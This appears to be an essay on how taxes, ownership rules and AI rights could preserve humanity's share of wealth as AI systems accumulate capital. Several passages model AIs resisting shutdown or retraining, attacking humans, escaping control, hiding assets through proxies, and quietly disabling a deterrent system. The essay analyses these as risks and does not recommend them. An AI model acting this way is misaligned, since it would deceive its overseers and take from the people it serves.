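The levy must also reach every AI owner. Even a small gap in enforcement eventually defeats it, because the untaxed owners' wealth grows faster than everyone else's. Suppose humans hold 45 percent of all wealth, taxed AI owners hold 45 percent and untaxed AI owners hold 10 percent. A 1.75 percent levy keeps humans level with the taxed owners, but the untaxed owners' wealth grows 1.75 percentage points a year faster. After 126 years, the untaxed owners hold half of all wealth and humans hold a quarter.

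Identifying AI owners would be hard, since an AI system can control money that legally belongs to a company or a person. A flat tax on everybody's wealth avoids this problem if only humans receive the revenue. If humans own H, AI systems own A and the tax rate is τ, humans pay τH and get back τ(H + A). They gain τA, the same amount they would gain from taxing only AI owners at that rate. The tax office still needs to find the assets and count the people, but it doesn't need to know which assets are used to pursue an AI system's goals.

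### Which tax to use

Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, which takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes. They admit that it would slow growth by discouraging saving, which drives growth in an automated economy. They would accept this because they see almost no other way to limit inequality, and because spreading ownership of capital also spreads power.

The loss could be large. Suppose humans and AI owners each hold half of all wealth, the return is 10 percent and nobody changes their spending because of the levy. With a 1.75 percent levy, both groups' wealth grows 7.75 percent a year. Without it, human wealth grows 6 percent and the AI owners' wealth 9.5 percent. After a century, the world economy is only about a third as large with the levy as without it, but humans are almost six times as rich. In this example, humans gain in both share and living standards, and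 the AI owners bear the whole loss.

An AI system that owns capital could avoid progressive tax rates more easily than a person could. It could make a thousand copies of itself and divide its fortune among them, so that each copy is taxed at a lower rate. A flat rate removes this advantage, and a government can still help poorer people by paying everyone the same amount.

It may also be better to tax returns than wealth. As calculated earlier, people with a γ of 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent spend more of their wealth when returns rise, so the spending gap widens. A 1.75 percent wealth levy would hold their share at 32 percent if returns were 10 percent, but at only 3 percent if returns were 100 percent. A 17.5 percent tax on returns would raise as much as the levy at a 10 percent return and ten times as much at a 100 percent return, and it would hold the share between 32 and 35 percent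 across that range. But it would have to cover gains on unsold assets, because a patient owner may never sell.

#### Consumption and inheritance taxes

A flat tax on consumption has the opposite strengths. Trammell and Patel note that if output is proportional to capital and the government pays the revenue out equally, the tax doesn't discourage saving, because it reduces what people can buy by the same proportion every year. But it leaves patient owners free to accumulate capital until they have all of it. This makes the tax nearly useless for protecting the human share, since an AI owner that spends nothing pays no tax. Mowshowitz objects for this reason that consumption taxes would speed up human disempowerment. Trammell and Patel also warn that owners may delay spending in the hope of a lower rate later.

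Inheritance taxes work well on people. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than taxing the living does. But AI owners need never die, and Mowshowitz thinks very rich people might not either. A government could instead tax these owners at fixed intervals. Britain does this with many trusts, which can owe up to 6 percent of their value every ten years, equivalent to about 0.6 percent a year. A charge every 30 years would have to take 41 percent to match a yearly levy of 1.75 percent.

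#### Forcing savers to spend

Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum spending rule for individuals, like the one American foundations face. If everyone had to spend at least 4 percent of their wealth a year, the spending gap would disappear and the human share would stay where it was. The rule is simple, and politicians wouldn't have to call it a tax, although it amounts to a 100 percent tax on saving above the limit.

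Requiring AI owners to spend would also be very wasteful. An AI owner that would rather reinvest would have to use up an extra 3.5 percent of its wealth each year on something it values less, and people would get none of it. Mowshowitz doubts that lawmakers could even define spending, and imagines owners destroying vast resources to comply. Trammell and Patel instead expect owners to evade the rule by counting research and other disguised investments as spending. A levy seems clearly better for humans because it would transfer wealth from AI owners to people.

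The same idea makes more sense for people. Trammell and Patel think a maximum spending rate might be necessary to stop poorer people from running down assets that they and their heirs will always depend on. A cap also reduces the levy needed. If people could spend only 2 percent, the spending gap would be 1.5 points, and holding a 90 percent share would take a levy of 1.35 percent instead of 3.15 percent.

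In the table, humans start with a 90 percent share. People spend 4 percent of their wealth and AI owners spend 0.5 percent, unless a rule changes these rates. In the consumption tax row, the AI owners' 0.5 percent includes the tax, and people reinvest the tax collected from AI owners.

| Rule | Human share after a century | Human share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 21% | 0% |
| Human spending capped at 2% | 67% | 0% |
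| Levy of 1.75%, all spent by recipients | 61% | 0% |
| Tax that takes half of all consumption spending | 25% | 7% |
| Charge of 6% on AI owners every ten years | 41% | 18% |
| Levy of 1.75%, added to human capital | 71% | 50% |
| Levy of 3.15%, added to human capital | 90% | 90% |
| Minimum spending of 4% for everyone | 90% | 90% |

### Capital that can leave

A government can tax only what it can reach. Owners can already move capital to low-tax countries more easily than workers can move there, and Trammell and Patel expect automation to make moving capital even easier.

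Most factories and data centres can't move, but their owners can build the next ones elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, the investor will have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax country after about eight years at a 5 percent return. At a 100 percent return, this takes about five months. Fast depreciation also helps owners leave. If the equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year, as graphics processors do, and the return after depreciation is 10 percent, the investor can reach the same two-to-one ratio in a year by not replacing what wears out in the high-tax country.

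The need for labour also limits where capital can go today. A chip plant, for example, needs thousands of skilled people living nearby. Robot factories could operate in empty deserts, and eventually in international waters or in space, where no country has the authority to tax them.

Powerful countries can currently punish tax havens. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American clients, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. This worked partly because havens have small populations, which limit the size of their economies. In an automated economy, capital could grow without people. A haven with 1 percent of the world's capital that grew 20 points a year faster than everyone else would overtake the rest of the world combined in 23 years, after which nobody could threaten it.

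Governments could instead tax land and natural resources, since nobody can move those abroad or stop producing them. But land and resources earn only about 5 percent of world income today, and the tax can't raise more than that. If returns are 10 percent and everyone owns resources in proportion to their wealth, taxing all of that income would equal an annual levy of only 0.5 percent on wealth, enough to hold a human share of 14 percent. The tax could raise far more if land and resources came to earn a larger share of income, as Trammell and Patel expect.

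Trammell and Patel conclude that a capital tax would work only under a worldwide agreement. They see some hope in AI systems that could catch cheating quickly and make threats of punishment credible. Mowshowitz is less worried about tax havens on Earth, because countries can restrict the movement of capital and strong states can impose their will on weak ones. He thinks the harder problem is whether those with real power would still want to tax themselves for everyone else's benefit.

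### Whether AIs should be allowed to own anything

People could try to prevent AIs that own capital from existing, instead of taxing them. Beren wants humanity to block AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, and to remain the only source of long-term plans. This would still allow agents that run a business process or organise an event. Beren thinks companies have little reason to build fully independent agents, since obedient ones are more useful to them. Independent agents would more likely come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy. Governments could slow that increase by requiring AI systems that humans can audit and control.

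An effective ban on AI ownership would be better than any levy. Without AI owners there is no spending gap, so people could spend 4 percent of their wealth forever and still own everything. But a ban on legal ownership, which is roughly the law today, doesn't stop an AI system from controlling assets through a company or a willing person. If AI owners acquired 0.01 percent of all wealth undetected, they would hold half of it in about 260 years with a 3.5-point spending gap. A strict ban would also limit delegation, because a trustee that invests for a century has to make long-term plans. The law would have to distinguish a loyal trustee from an independent agent, which auditors find difficult.

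#### The case for giving AIs rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that denying AIs property is dangerous. An owner can switch off or retrain any AI whose goals differ from the owner's, so a capable AI has a strong reason to resist. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

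One proposal would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, much as corporations can. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 points to each side, 1,667 deals are together worth more than a successful attack. Basic protections, such as a right not to be switched off, wouldn't achieve this, because they only transfer value from humans to AIs, and the AIs would expect humans to take it back.

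Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more deals. But a player that discounts the future places only a finite value on endless trade. If the sides make one deal a year, peace is worth more than 5,000 points only to a player with an annual discount rate below 0.06 percent. If they make a deal every day, a rate below about 22 percent is enough. The patience that lets AI owners outgrow people would therefore also give them a reason to keep the peace, as long as they still gained from trading with people.

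Under full automation, the rights might not protect humans. Salib and Goldstein concede that the rights would fail if humans had nothing to offer, because AIs would then do best by seizing human resources. They hope that human work will stay useful even to AIs that are better at everything. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because human workers don't use up chips, but an AI short of energy would not, because people need energy too. AIs might also buy assets from humans, but only until humans had sold them all.

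#### Property as a shared rule

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with property of their own would have the same reason to leave human rentiers alone that the other 49 American states have to leave Alaskans alone. Those states could amend the constitution and take everything Alaskans own, which Assadi puts at about $1 trillion. They don't, mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next and would stop investing. Like Hanson's argument about pensioners, this one doesn't depend on human work.

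Assadi accepts that this fails if a single AI becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else, or if AIs coordinate so well that they no longer need property to avoid conflict with each other. He puts the chance of an explosive takeoff driven by software alone at 5 to 10 percent. Otherwise he expects many kinds of AI to develop within human institutions, where Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach already respect each other's property despite their unequal power.

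The best reply to Assadi's argument that expropriation frightens other owners is that owners can agree to rob one group and stop there. Mowshowitz says this has often happened to groups that were rich but otherwise powerless, and expects AIs to do it to humans if humans don't lose their wealth fast enough by other means. Salib and Goldstein describe a case that supports both sides. After the Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of rich merchants of Jewish descent, foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal, but this didn't stop the Inquisition.

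A bigger limitation is that secure property rights wouldn't keep the human share from falling. AIs that own property could keep their wages and reinvest them, so the human share would fall as the odds formula describes, without anyone breaking the law. Some supporters of AI rights accept this. Matthew Barnett distinguishes between losing influence peacefully and violently, and compares people to aristocrats who grew richer while their class declined. He thinks it would be wrong to deny a sophisticated mind freedom because it isn't biological. In his view, AI rights protect people's safety and comfort, and humanity has no special claim to a constant fraction of wealth.

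#### Rights with a levy

AI rights and a levy could work together. Salib and Goldstein point out that the law can threaten an AI with fines if it owns property. They would ban AIs from buying weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight, and would require them to disclose how they use computing power. These disclosures would also help a tax office find AI wealth.

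They warn that extortionate taxes would cancel the benefits of granting rights. A 1.75 percent levy takes 17.5 percent of a 10 percent return, and a 3.15 percent levy takes about a third. Companies and workers pay similar rates today, so neither levy seems extortionate.

But a levy also leaves AI owners with less to lose from a war. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more. In general, if AI owners would win with probability p and the war would destroy a fraction d, the most that humans can hold without making war attractive to AI owners is

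1 − p(1 − d)

In the example, humans can hold up to 60 percent of wealth before AI owners would expect to gain by fighting. If the AI owners' chance of winning is 90 percent, that limit is 28 percent, and a levy that held the human share at 90 percent would give them a strong reason to fight. The calculation treats AI owners as a single player that cares only about its fraction of wealth. If Assadi is right that they would fear one another, humans could safely hold more. Still, the calculation suggests that a tax law can't for long keep the human share far above what people could defend.

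### What property is worth when nobody needs people

Kulveit writes that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company. The row has value only because a state can detect violations of the right, has the force to stop them and is willing to enforce the right neutrally. Economists usually take this for granted. Anyone who forecasts that human shareholders will live on their dividends is therefore also making a forecast about who will control the courts and the police.

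Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why people might lose that control without a coup or rebellion. The paper gives a fuller version of Kulveit's objection to Trammell and Patel, that states would stop depending on people. Today workers pay the taxes, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay or soften a bad order. If AI systems do these jobs, a government can carry on without its people's cooperation. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft and explain the laws.

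Relative disempowerment, in the paper's terms, is a fall in people's share of the economy without a fall in their living standards. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Relative disempowerment need not lead to absolute disempowerment, but people with a very small share would be vulnerable to a sharp rise in energy prices.

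A levy makes people depend more on the state, which Kulveit and colleagues see as a danger. If people live on what the government takes from AI owners, they no longer fund the government, and it can cut them off. Rulers who live on oil revenue, for example, need little tax from their citizens and can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still staff its army, courts and tax offices. Paying the levy in shares that people own directly would reduce this dependence, though the state would still have to enforce their ownership.

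#### Two reasons to doubt human owners would stay in charge

The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds it odd to imagine AI that has fantastic abilities but remains under human control and the property law of 2025. He thinks an AI that escapes human control is more realistic. He also expects that if AI did create abundance, people's ideas about property would change considerably. That change wouldn't necessarily be bad for most people. Voters who thought nobody should own a galaxy might take it from a human billionaire and share it out, which would leave the human share unchanged.

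Mowshowitz argues that once people have neither useful work nor the power to cause trouble, any support for those without capital is charity. He adds that charity could be enough to live on comfortably, because a tiny tax on an enormous economy would make everyone rich by today's standards. But people who depend on charity have no way to insist on a particular share.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three outcomes that such arguments can confuse. AI systems could control people illegitimately, prevent them from building decent lives, or take away humanity's influence over civilisation's direction. Bales finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and considers the case for expecting this speculative. So evidence that people are losing influence over the economy isn't by itself evidence that they will lose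 their homes.

#### What welfare states show

Rich countries already support many people who don't work, as Trammell and Ho note, and on average spend around 8 percent of national output on public pensions. If a country's wealth is about five times its yearly output, this spending equals 1.6 percent of its wealth a year, almost as much as the levy needed to hold humanity's share at 50 percent. Beren expects human political power to outlast human economic power, and sees the growth of welfare states as a reason to think that people who no longer contribute to the economy will still receive a good part of its output.

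This is decent evidence that voters will tolerate transfers on the necessary scale, but weaker evidence about a world without workers, because pensioners vote and most of them once paid taxes. Pensioners also spend most of what they receive, so even a welfare state that lasted for centuries might keep people comfortable while their share of the capital disappeared.

#### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel think people might keep political power after they stop being useful, because power can also come from the ability to do damage. If many people could cause serious harm, for instance with an engineered virus, governments would have to take their demands seriously. Trammell and Patel hope societies can find a way to spread enough of this power for people to demand a say in laws, but not enough to cause a global catastrophe.

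Kulveit replies that a virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. If the threat worked, it would make free people a liability, and a self-interested state would want to have fewer people and guard them more closely. He also expects predictive policing to stop revolts before they begin. Both of his main points are strong. Most people would also be unwilling to carry out the threat, since its victims would be other people.

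Salib and Goldstein suggest a weapon that addresses the point about machines. Humans could build a system to cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked, which would hurt AIs badly and people much less. This raises d in the formula for the share humans can defend. If AI owners had a 90 percent chance of winning but the war would destroy 60 percent of what they wanted, humans could hold up to 64 percent instead of 28 percent.

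Such a system would still make people a liability, and AI owners would have a strong reason to disable it quietly before challenging anyone's property. It could also go off by mistake. With a 0.5 percent chance of an accident each year, it would probably work as intended for decades, but the chance of at least one accident in a century would be 39 percent.
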